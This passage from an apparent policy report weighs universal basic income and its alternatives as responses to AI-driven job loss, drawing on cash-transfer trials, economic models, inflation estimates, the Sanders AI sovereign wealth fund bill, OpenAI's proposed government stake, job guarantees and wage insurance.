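Britain's Universal Credit merged benefit programs but still pays for different needs. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Universal credit* (2024) explains that it combines support for people out of work with help for housing, children and people whose health limits their work. About 8 million families will be entitled to it once the transition is complete. It costs an average of £2.5 billion a year more than the old system, yet many families lost money, according to the institute's *Universal credit will define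 Conservative governments' legacy*. Some families' incomes changed by thousands of pounds. So even a merger that adds funding and does not introduce a universal payment can leave many people worse off.

Browne and Immervoll discuss several other ways to limit the losses:

| Design | Main drawback | Administration that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Small UBI added to existing benefits | Too little to live on | Nearly all of it |
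| Payment only for people who work, look for work or do other useful activities | Excludes some people | Checks on what people do |
| Limited number of payments in a lifetime | Money can run out | Records of past payments |
| Full UBI for each new generation of young adults | Takes decades to reach everyone | Old system for older people, plus the new one |

The economist Tony Atkinson proposed a payment tied to useful activities, which he called a participation income. It would save much money only if the conditions were strict, and strict conditions would bring back the monitoring that a UBI is supposed to end. Starting a UBI with young adults would cause fewer losses, because few of them have built up rights to unemployment benefits or pensions. But young disabled adults would still need extra support, and the program would not help a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI soon after it begins.

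*Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* summarizes work by Ghatak and Maniquet, who see a reasonable case for a UBI in only two situations. The first is in a developing country whose existing welfare institutions make it harder to help the poor. The second is as a short-term addition to benefits that depend on people's circumstances. A wealthy country could use a UBI in this second way to share some of the gains from AI, but it would have to pay for both the UBI and the existing benefits.

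## What do cash payments do to work, well-being and prices?

Most people who receive regular cash payments work about as much as before, or slightly less. In a large US trial, employment fell by about 4 percentage points and well-being improved for only a year. A smaller German trial found no clear change in work and lasting gains in mental health. No trial has tested a large, permanent payment to a whole country, funded by that country's own taxes. Whether such a payment would raise prices depends mainly on how the government funded it and how much more the economy could produce.

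The table shows four trials and the nearest thing to a permanent universal payment, Alaska's annual dividend.

| Place | Payment | Length | Who received it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes | 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month |
| Germany | €1,200 a month | 3 years, 2021–2024 | 107 people living alone | 1,580 similar people |
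| Finland | €560 a month | 2 years, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | Other unemployed people on the usual benefits |
| Kenya | About $22 a month | 12 years, from 2018 | All adults in 44 villages | 100 villages without payments |
| Alaska | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Permanent, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | A weighted average of other states |

The four trials assigned people or villages to the payment at random, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the money.

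### Less work in Texas and Illinois

The nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund, organized the US trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of at most three times the poverty line. Their households had earned an average of $29,900 in 2019, so an extra $1,000 a month was a 40 percent increase.

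Work fell moderately among recipients, according to the paper's January 2026 revision. Their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, which was 63 percent. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, compared with an average of about 30, and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5 percent.

Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, bringing the whole household's loss of other income to roughly $3,200 a year. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so their households lost about 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar and still had $8,200 more a year overall. The government lost only about 4 cents in tax per dollar paid out, because people on low incomes pay low tax rates.

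The trial gives little support to Scott Santens's prediction that secure incomes would help people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job. Recipients who were out of work stayed out for about 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8, but they did not find better jobs. Their hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the results rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. Those in their 20s may have studied more, though the difference could be due to chance. But these workers had not recently lost their jobs to AI, and people who had lost a career might use the money differently.

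In the first year, recipients were happier and less stressed than the comparison group, and had better mental health and food security. These gains had faded by the second year, so a one-year trial would have made the payments look successful. Physical health did not improve.

The trial added cash to existing benefits. The organizers excluded people who received SSI, disability insurance or subsidized housing, because they could have lost that help by taking the payments. Illinois also passed a law to protect recipients' food assistance and several other benefits. The results therefore don't show how a disabled person would fare with a UBI in place of SSI.

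### Why smaller pilots seem to disagree

Supporters of guaranteed income often report that employment rises. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo covering more than 40 US pilots, concluded that cash strengthens employment. It reported that full-time work among participants rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs.

A rise in employment among recipients does not by itself show that the cash caused it. In the Texas and Illinois trial, 58 percent of recipients had a job when they enrolled, between October 2019 and October 2020, and about 72 percent had one in later surveys. Employment in the comparison group rose to 74 percent over the same period.

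Randomized pilots avoid this problem, but most are too small to detect a moderate effect. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 were randomized and had published results on employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in those 30, but only four of them had 500 or more recipients. If a pilot compares 100 recipients with 100 other people, and about 60 percent of each group would normally have jobs, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 points in either direction, so researchers could not distinguish a 4-point fall from no change.

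Many pilots also pay less. Vivalt and colleagues cite one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year and found no significant effect on work.

### Lasting gains in Germany

About 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, and more than 2 million people applied to take part, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The researchers chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month after tax.

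Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found almost no difference in employment between recipients and the comparison group. Recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less, the same drop as in the US trial, and there was a small shift from full-time to part-time jobs. With only 107 recipients, both changes could be due to chance. According to one researcher's university, WU Vienna, both the public and academic experts had expected the payments to reduce work by much more.

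The effects on well-being were large. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary, and life satisfaction improved by 0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.43 would lift someone from the middle of the group to above about two-thirds of it. Recipients also slept more, spent more time with friends and saved about a third of the money. Eighteen months after the last payment, nearly all of the improvement in well-being remained, although recipients were no longer clearly more satisfied with their incomes.

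These are people's own ratings, and people in the comparison group knew they had each missed out on €43,200. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations, perhaps partly from disappointment, while recipients' rose by 0.31. Bohmann and colleagues tested for bias from disappointment and other sources, and consider it unlikely to explain the results.

### Finland, Kenya and Alaska

Finland's trial changed the reward for work more than it changed people's incomes. Kela, the benefits agency, replaced basic unemployment benefits with a basic income of about the same size, €560 a month. People who stayed unemployed were hardly better off, but those who took a full-time job kept the €560 on top of their wages. Recipients also no longer had to look for work to receive the money.

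Despite the stronger incentive, employment did not change significantly in the first year. In the second, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits that year, so the cause is unclear. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Jouko Verho and others that also found no effect on employment. In a survey near the end, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 and the comparison group at 6.8. Fewer than a third of recipients and about a fifth of the comparison group answered, so respondents may not have been typical.

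The charity GiveDirectly runs the Kenyan trial, whose payments last by far the longest. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 on roughly the first two years. People did not work less overall, but they moved from working for others to working for themselves, and villages had more businesses, with higher earnings. An earlier survey during the pandemic found modest reductions in hunger, illness and depression. A single payment of about $500 did at least as much for businesses as the monthly payments, probably because people could buy equipment or stock at once. Many poor villagers lack the money to start a business that would pay well, so the results may not carry over to a rich country.

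Alaska pays its dividend from a state fund that invests oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states that matched it before the payments began, because almost all Alaskans receive the dividend, leaving too few non-recipients in the state for a comparison. After the payments began, employment in Alaska was almost the same as in that average, but the share of residents working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. Some people may have cut their hours, and others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working.

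| Place | Employment | Hours | Earnings | Health | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | Down 4.1 points | Down 1.3 a week | Own income down $1,800 a year | No lasting gain | Up in the first year only |
| Germany | No clear change | Down 1.3 a week, possibly by chance | No clear change | Mental health up | Up, and lasting |
| Finland | No change in year 1, slight rise in year 2 | Not measured | No clear change | Less stress and depression reported | Up, in a survey few answered |
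| Kenya | No overall change | Less wage work, more self-employment | Business income up | Modest gains | Not comparable |
| Alaska | No clear change | More part-time work | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |

### How different are the US and German results?

The two trials estimated the same drop in hours worked, and their ranges for the effect on employment overlap. Allowing for chance, employment in the US trial fell by about 1 to 7 percentage points, while the German result lies between a 5-point fall and a 5-point rise. The German trial may have been too small to detect an effect like the American one.

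If the difference in employment between the trials is real, the kinds of jobs people had may explain part of it. At the start of the US trial, 44 percent of workers wanted more or fewer hours. Someone whose employer won't offer shorter shifts may have to quit to get more free time. In Germany, people seem to have moved toward part-time jobs. More than 40 percent of US recipients also had no job when the trial began, so many could respond by taking longer to find one. Far fewer of the Germans could do this. Many US recipients also had partners, who could share the money and the free time.

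The difference between the two trials' mental health results is too large to be due to chance. The US trial rules out an average improvement of more than 0.028 standard deviations, about a tenth of the German result. If money matters most to poorer people, as is usually assumed, the US trial should have found the larger improvement, because its recipients were poorer. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German recipients benefited more because they lived alone and each decided how to spend the whole €1,200, while the average US payment went to a household of three. They also point to Germany's nearly universal health insurance and stronger safety net. Neither trial tested these explanations.

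The reasons Finland and Alaska differ from the US trial are clearer. Finns who stayed unemployed had little extra income to fund time off work. Alaska's dividend is only about a tenth of the US trial's annual payment, though each family member receives one, so families get about $3,900 a year on average.

Alaska's payments may also create jobs. Based on earlier studies of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculated that the dividend should lower employment by 1.7 percentage points because people would choose to work less. But recipients also spend the money in local stores and restaurants, which should raise employment by about 1.0 point as those businesses hire more staff. The expected net effect is a fall of 0.7 points, which is small enough to be hard to detect. A trial that pays 1,000 people spread across large cities like Dallas and Chicago doesn't noticeably raise local demand,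 so it can measure only how much recipients reduce their own work, not the jobs their spending would create.

### What no trial has tested

The recipients in these trials got money from someone else, but under a national UBI, people would also pay the taxes that funded it. In the earlier example of a $12,000 payment and a 25 percent tax on earnings, a worker earning $48,000 gains nothing overall but keeps 25 cents less of each extra dollar. The trials do not measure how that worker would respond. People who earn more than that would lose money overall. They might work more to make up the loss, or less because they keep less of what they earn.

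A payment funded by owners of AI would be closer to those in the trials, since most recipients would get the money without a new tax on their wages. It would also resemble Alaska's dividend, which comes from investments rather than taxes on residents' work.

Three years is also too short to test how people plan their lives. A 22-year-old who expects the money to stop will probably still prepare for a career. With a guaranteed $12,000 a year for life, the same person might choose an easier job, study longer or never look for full-time work. In theory, recipients of a temporary payment should save about 90 percent of it, which in the US trial would have meant spending only about $95 more a month. They spent much more. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that people treated the payments as ordinary spending money, so their behavior may be a better guide to a lasting payment than theory suggests.

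Alaska's payments avoid the problem of a short trial, and Kenya's 12-year payments reduce it. But neither program combines payments large enough to live on with a rich economy. No trial took place in a country with a permanent shortage of jobs, which is the situation the AI argument is about.

### What economy-wide models add

Economists try to fill these gaps with models of a whole economy. They simulate households that decide over a lifetime how much to work, save and study. They then add a UBI, raise taxes until the government's budget balances, and let wages and interest rates adjust. Dynan and colleagues cite three such models, whose results differ mainly because they were used to study different questions.

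André Luduvice (2024) compared two versions of a UBI for the United States. In the first, the government spread its existing spending on means-tested benefits equally among everyone. People worked about as much as before but saved more, because they could no longer count on extra help if their income fell. The additional savings funded more investment, so the economy grew. In the second, the government paid $1,000 a month, funded by a much higher consumption tax. People worked less and the economy shrank.

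Average well-being moved in the opposite direction from the size of the economy. People alive when the policy began were worse off on average under the first version, which made the economy larger, and better off under the second. Families that save more because they fear losing their income add to investment, but they would prefer to be insured against that loss.

Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández (2024) added parents' choices about their children. In their model, a UBI helps many adults who are alive when it starts, especially older workers without degrees, who have little time left to learn new skills. Over time, the higher taxes reduce the reward for education, so parents invest less in their children's skills. The next generation earns less, and the government has to raise tax rates again to fund the same payment. Future generations would be better off without the UBI. In an earlier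 version of the paper, they modeled automation as a higher risk of losing work and concluded that a UBI might be useful as a temporary measure.

The effect on later generations depends on parents and children responding to taxes in this way. Cash did not appear to discourage study in the German trial, where slightly more recipients than non-recipients were in training, but the trial did not include a new tax on their later earnings.

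Juan Carlos Conesa, Bo Li and Qian Li (2023) built the third model. In all these models, a larger payment requires a larger tax, and the choice of tax matters as much as the payment. Taxes on wages and on consumption both reduce the reward for work, but a consumption tax also reaches people who live on their wealth. The results also depend on whether the UBI replaces other benefits, and on whether the economist counts only people now living or also their descendants.

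These models are based on an economy in which people do most of the work. If AI did most of it, taxes on machines could fund a UBI, and much of the damage from taxing wages would disappear. Education might also add less to earnings, which would weaken the argument about future generations.

### Would a UBI raise prices?

Extra spending raises prices when businesses cannot produce enough to meet it. A restaurant with empty tables can serve more customers at the same prices, but if it is full, customers with extra cash will compete for the same tables and the restaurant can raise its prices. A UBI is therefore more likely to cause inflation when the economy is already near capacity.

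Funding matters even more. Suppose the government pays every adult $12,000 a year, at a gross cost of $3.24 trillion, and raises the money through taxes. On the earlier rough estimate, about $890 billion would move from people who lose overall to people who gain. If the gainers spend 90 cents of each dollar and the losers cut their spending by 60 cents, total spending rises by:

$890 billion × (0.90 − 0.60) = $267 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP

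If the government created the $3.24 trillion instead of raising taxes, nobody would have to cut back. With recipients spending an average of 75 cents of each dollar, total spending would rise by:

$3.24 trillion × 0.75 = $2.43 trillion, or 7.6 percent of GDP

That is about nine times as much, not counting further effects as the money circulates. The central bank could probably offset the first increase by raising interest rates a little, but offsetting the second would take far higher rates.

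Some prices could rise even if the average did not. People on low incomes spend a larger share of their money on rent and food, while people who lose from the taxes might cut back on vacations or investments. Farmers and shops can usually supply more food, but in a city that blocks new apartments, landlords could capture part of the UBI by raising rents. Rents would rise less where builders could add housing, or where the monthly payment helped people move to cheaper areas.

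### The price evidence from Kenya

The best experiment on prices is a separate GiveDirectly program in rural Kenya. It gave a one-time payment worth about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in an area of 653 villages. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) tracked prices in local markets as the money arrived. At their peak, the payments equaled more than 15 percent of the local economy, yet prices rose only about 0.1 percent on average. Each dollar given also increased local economic activity by about $2.50, and people who received no money gained too.

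One explanation is that local businesses had spare capacity. A miller with only a few customers a day, for example, can grind more grain without buying another machine. Shops could also bring in goods from other parts of Kenya.

The experiment shows that even a very large infusion of cash need not cause inflation. But the money came from donors abroad, so nobody in the area had to pay more tax. A whole country cannot bring in extra goods from its neighbors as easily as a group of villages can, and it may have fewer idle workers and machines. With US unemployment at 4.0 percent, a large UBI funded by new money would probably raise prices much more than the experiment did.

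If AI shifted income from workers to owners, the shortfall in spending that Dynan and colleagues warn of could leave businesses with spare capacity. Moving some of that income to people who would spend it might then put people and machines back to work before it pushed up prices.

### Could AI output prevent inflation?

Elon Musk argues that AI output would keep government checks from causing inflation. His argument is sound if output grows as fast as spending. If both rise by 10 percent, average prices need not change, but if spending rises by 10 percent and output by only 2 percent, prices rise by about 8 percent.

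Faster growth would also let the government create more money safely, but much less than a UBI would cost. Suppose the money that the central bank has issued equals a fifth of GDP and stays at that share. If output grows by 10 percent a year and the central bank wants 2 percent inflation, total spending can grow by about 12 percent, and so can the money it has issued:

0.20 × 12% = 2.4% of GDP a year

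At today's scale, that is about $770 billion, or $2,250 per resident. With 2 percent output growth, the figure is only $750 per resident. A $15,000 payment would therefore still depend mostly on taxes, even in a boom far larger than any the United States has experienced, and Musk's "universal high income" would cost more.

Payments could also push up prices if they began before AI had increased production. Checks can go out within weeks, but factories, power plants and robots take years to build, so households would have more money to spend before there were more goods to buy. AI also cannot create more land in central London or more seats at a popular concert, so their prices could rise even as manufactured goods became cheaper.

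### Is less work a problem if jobs are scarce?

When employers need workers, the economy produces less if people stop working. Suppose 100 people want work and there are 98 jobs. If a UBI persuades four of them not to work, only 96 remain, and two jobs go unfilled. But if AI has left only 80 jobs for the same 100 people, employers can still fill every job without those four. Unemployment falls from 20 to 16, and the government collects the same taxes on wages. For this reason, Dynan and colleagues suggest that policymakers may not worry much about people working less if there are permanently too few jobs.

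The loss of output also shrinks as machines do more of the work. A 5 percent fall in work reduces output by roughly 5 percent times the labor share, which is the share of national income that workers earn. Output therefore falls by about 3 percent if the labor share is 60 percent, but by only about 0.5 percent if it is 10 percent. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, human thinking is no longer essential to production once AI can perform every essential task, so businesses could replace people who chose to leave.

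People who leave work also gain free time. Vivalt and colleagues note that US recipients chose more of it even though it meant less income, which suggests they valued it highly. But someone who wants a job and can't find one is in a different position from someone who quits an exhausting job to spend more time at home. A UBI would not by itself give the person looking for work the purpose or company that a job can provide.

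Even if jobs were scarce overall, some employers could still be short of workers. A laid-off call center agent would need years of training to replace a nurse. If generous payments led nurses to cut their hours or discouraged young people from training for the job, patients would wait longer even with many people unemployed. US employers also still need most of the people who want to work, so a fall in work like the one in Texas and Illinois would be a real loss today.

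## Would public ownership, guaranteed jobs or targeted aid work better?

As long as other jobs exist, aid for people who lose work would help them more than a universal income, at a small fraction of the cost. Guaranteed public jobs could give people a purpose as well as pay, but governments would struggle to create millions of useful ones. Public ownership of AI companies would pay little at first. It would matter most if AI made those companies far more valuable and most income went to their owners.

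### How much a fund could pay

A public wealth fund that earns 7 percent a year while prices rise by 3 percent can pay out about 4 percent a year without losing purchasing power. At that rate, each $1 trillion in the fund provides $40 billion a year, or $117 per US resident.

The table applies the 4 percent rate to the 5 percent stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered the government, and to the 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies that the government would take under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders.

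| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, if the company were worth $3 trillion | $150 billion | $18 |
| 5% of all companies covered by the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $82 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $819 |
| Fund large enough for a full universal income | $128 trillion | $15,000 |

The last fund would be worth four times as much as the country produces in a year.

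Universal basic capital gives people the investments themselves. Ownership is now very unequal. The Gini scale runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite scores of 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of listed shares.

Dynan and colleagues describe two ways to design the accounts. In one, people would receive a claim on a public fund at birth, which they could not sell, and draw a pension from it in old age. In the other, they would receive ordinary shares at 18 and could sell them at any time. A $20,000 account that pays 4 percent provides $800 a year, but an owner who sells it to pay off a debt gets no more income from it. An account that held only listed shares would also miss part of the AI boom, because private companies now account for 19 percent of US corporate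 capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to create an AI sovereign wealth fund. Companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, AI data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would owe a tax of half their shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office promised more than $1,000 a year for everyone. That figure is correct if the fund pays out 5 percent of its value, as the bill requires, and the entire payout is distributed as cash. But the government could also spend the money on health care, education and housing, according to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

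Companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the government, so an investor who had owned 10 percent would now own 5 percent. The company would not need any cash, so even AI developers with no profits could pay the tax.

The idea comes from the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. *Sharing the Algorithm* presents the tax partly as compensation to the public, whose writing, pictures and conversations AI companies used to train their models. The settlement of a lawsuit against Clearview offers a small precedent, since it gave the people the company had harmed a 23 percent stake in the business.

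A fund that holds shares would still need cash to pay people. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, more than customers worldwide now spend on generative AI. Profitable chip and cloud companies could pay dividends, but many AI developers could not. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year instead, its stake would halve in about 14 years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that the fund keep its shares and borrow against them, according to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*.

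The tax is also less of a "one-time" charge than Sanders suggests. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that it would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, which would keep the government's stake at 50 percent. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it publicly owned, sells shares to raise $10 billion for a data center. It must give the government the same number of shares for free. If the data center is worth what it cost, the company is worth $110 billion after the sale. The government owns $55 billion, the new investors own $10 billion, and the original private owners have $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The original owners would break even only if the data center were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

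The tax would also discourage investment in new companies. Suppose an investor is considering putting $10 million into a startup, with a one in ten chance that the stake will be worth $150 million and a nine in ten chance that it will be worth nothing. The average return is $15 million. If the investor would lose half the shares when the startup succeeds, the average return falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the $10 million invested, so the investor doesn't invest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment and could slow AI, but they consider the present harms of AI more serious.

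The courts might block the tax. If they treated it as a seizure of property, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, and the public would gain nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the largest constitutional question is whether the government may set a tax bill in something other than dollars. In the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, they point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland set and collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court called the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", a description that fits widely traded shares better than a stake in a private company.

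The bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

### Altman's move from cash to shares

Sam Altman proposed a form of public ownership in a 2021 essay, before the US cash trial he helped to fund had reported any results. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their value, in shares, to a fund that would distribute shares and cash to every adult. He argued that people who owned part of the economy would want it to do well. In 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", which would give each person part of an AI system's computing capacity to use, sell or donate. He later said that he had become less enthusiastic about cash alone, because people also need some say in the future.

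Computing capacity would be a poor substitute for income. Someone who needed to pay rent would have to sell it, and its price would probably fall as computers improved. Shares in AI companies would give their owner part of the profit from everyone's use of AI. But neither a small shareholding nor a share of computing capacity would give a person much say over what an AI company does.

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 paper. Companies would donate shares to the fund, which would pay returns "directly to citizens". Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* reported that Altman had in mind a mixture of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The paper also called for safety nets that start automatically. Altman described the paper as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public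 wealth fund* (2026).

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company, in the hope that other AI companies would do the same. None had agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. A voluntary stake avoids the legal problems of the Sanders bill but lets the companies decide how much the public gets.

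### Alaska's dividend and the durability of ownership

Supporters of public ownership argue that it would outlast a tax. Dynan and colleagues point out that a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling a public stake would face more political and legal obstacles. Alaska's experience supports this argument for the state's fund itself, but not for the payments the fund makes to residents.

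Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can't spend these savings, but legislators can spend the investment earnings. The fund now holds $89 billion, about $120,000 per resident. For decades, legislators paid residents a dividend based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend depends on a yearly budget decision.

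A 2018 law limits how much the state can take from the fund each year to about 5 percent of its average value, but the state still has to split that money between the dividend and public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-time energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. The latest dividend cost about $0.6 billion in total, while 5 percent of the fund's present value would be about $4.5 billion.

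The fund in the Sanders bill would have less protection than Alaska's, because a later Congress could change it with an ordinary law. Shares in people's own accounts would be harder for the government to take back, because that would mean taking private property.

Ownership has a clearer advantage over taxes on company profits, which companies can reduce by moving income abroad. This leaves more for their shareholders, which would include a public fund. In the earlier example of a British insurer, a license fee moves most of the profit from its AI service to a low-tax country. If the British government owned shares in the American parent company, it would benefit from that profit wherever the company reported it. A country with no AI companies could do the same, but it would have to buy the shares.

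### Risk and control

Sanders's office says companies would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would lose none of its own money. But if share prices halved, the $1,000 payment would halve too, perhaps during a recession, when people needed it most. If the government borrowed to buy shares instead, it could lose its own money.

AI could also succeed without making its developers rich. Windfall Trust warns that profits may go to chip makers or businesses that use AI, or that customers may get most of the benefit through low prices. A fund that owned a small part of every large company would be safer. It would also avoid having to define an AI company, a task Bearer-Friend and Polcz would leave to the Treasury. They suggest that large buyers of AI services report their purchases, and the Sanders bill would require this for purchases above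 $25 million.

Giving the government a say in how companies are run creates a different problem. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would choose representatives for each company's board. These representatives would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare, even at the company's expense. If they slowed a company down to protect jobs, they would also reduce the dividend. American Action Forum adds that officials with seats on the boards of rival companies could weaken competition, and that companies might use their connections to win contracts. A fund that never voted its shares would avoid most of these problems, but it would give up the influence that Sanders wants.

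The state would also profit from companies it regulates. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a 5 percent stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The offer became public days after the administration delayed such a release. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

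The government already has this conflict to some extent, since it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But it taxes OpenAI's competitors too. A stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor that company over the others.

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) overstate the agreement on public co-ownership of AI when they claim, in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, that it "now commands bipartisan consensus". Trump has discussed voluntary stakes, but his former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

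### Guaranteed jobs

More Americans would choose guaranteed work than a universal income. In a 2025 survey of 12,000 people, 67 percent thought a future with few traditional jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When respondents were asked how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work, 39 percent chose a public job program, 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult, and 24 percent were unsure. The question didn't include the cost of either option.

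Some evidence suggests that work provides more than pay. Men with long service who lose their jobs have much higher death rates in the following year, and their death rates stay elevated for at least two decades. But they lose income as well as work. An experiment in a refugee camp separated the two by giving some people jobs and others only cash. The jobs improved well-being more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. However, refugees in a camp have few other ways to spend their days, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

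A German study suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from society's expectation that people work. Long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they still had no job. The researchers attributed this to nobody expecting retired people to work. If AI made it normal for younger people not to work, they might feel less loss of purpose.

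In the 1930s, the United States created public jobs on a large scale through the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps, which each employed about 3 million people in a labor force of about 50 million. The same share of today's labor force would be about 10 million people per program. If each job cost $35,000 a year in pay and $15,000 for benefits, supervision and equipment, employing 10 million people would cost $500 billion a year, a tenth of the cost of a $15,000 universal income. The government would also benefit from the work itself if it was useful.

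Finding that much useful work is the main difficulty. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the jobs should need little training or equipment, give people a sense of purpose, and not replace private jobs. Construction no longer qualifies, because it depends on skilled workers and expensive machines. Caring for children and older people is more promising, and the Casar bill would fund some care jobs. But some care needs training, and not everyone who loses an office job would be good at it. A guarantee open to everyone could also attract workers from low-paid private jobs. If 10 million of them switched, the cost would double, but unemployment wouldn't fall.

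A job guarantee would also do nothing for people who cannot work. The disabled woman in the earlier examples would still need SSI or something like it.

If jobs were permanently scarce, the government could instead share them out by encouraging shorter workweeks or earlier retirement. One aim of Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older workers to leave jobs that younger people could take. Congress could lower the age for a full pension, now 67, but this would help only if employers hired people to fill the vacancies.

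### Unemployment pay and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance is the easiest kind of aid to expand because it already exists. It leaves out some workers, including many gig workers, and its old computer systems allowed errors and fraud during the pandemic. Longer benefits would give people time to retrain, but they may also delay the search for work, since research shows that people search harder when their benefits are about to end. This delay matters less when jobs are scarce, because searching harder can't help everyone find one. Economists have therefore calculated that benefits should be more generous at those times.

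Wage insurance helps people who find new jobs at lower pay. The United States tested it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. Those aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A call center agent who had earned $40,000 and took a job at $32,000 would have received $4,000 a year. Congress let the program lapse, and it does not cover anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

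Economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that wage insurance substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. They concluded that it paid for itself. Another study found that people eligible for it were more likely to be working after a layoff, and that their long-run earnings were about the same as those of similar workers. Wage insurance therefore did not seem to trap people in bad jobs, although it reduces the gain from finding a better one. If the agent's new job had paid $34,000 instead of $32,000, the insurance payments would have been $1,000 lower, offsetting half of the extra pay. These findings come from older workers, and younger ones might respond differently.

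Congress would have to decide who qualifies for targeted aid for workers displaced by AI. It is hard to prove that imports caused a layoff, and harder to prove that software did. Congress could cover everyone who lost a job in a mass layoff or a shrinking occupation, whatever the cause. Some people would consider the payments unfair, because two workers doing the same job for $32,000 would have different incomes if only one received them.

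Retraining has a mixed record, partly because many programs teach skills that local employers don't need. Programs that select applicants carefully and train them for industries that are hiring have produced large, lasting gains in earnings. Training through Trade Adjustment Assistance also raised earnings, but most of the effect had faded after ten years.

None of this helps young people who have never been hired. Windfall Trust mentions a proposal by Dean Ball and Anton Leicht to subsidize wages so that young people can gain experience. It also describes a study in which Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, not AI, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance. Other researchers found that, at companies that use AI, junior hiring fell even in jobs that people can't do from home. A subsidy that didn't depend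 on the cause would help in either case.

### Payments triggered by job loss

Alex Bores's "AI Dividend", funded partly by a token tax, would start automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds. OpenAI's April paper also proposes automatic safety nets.

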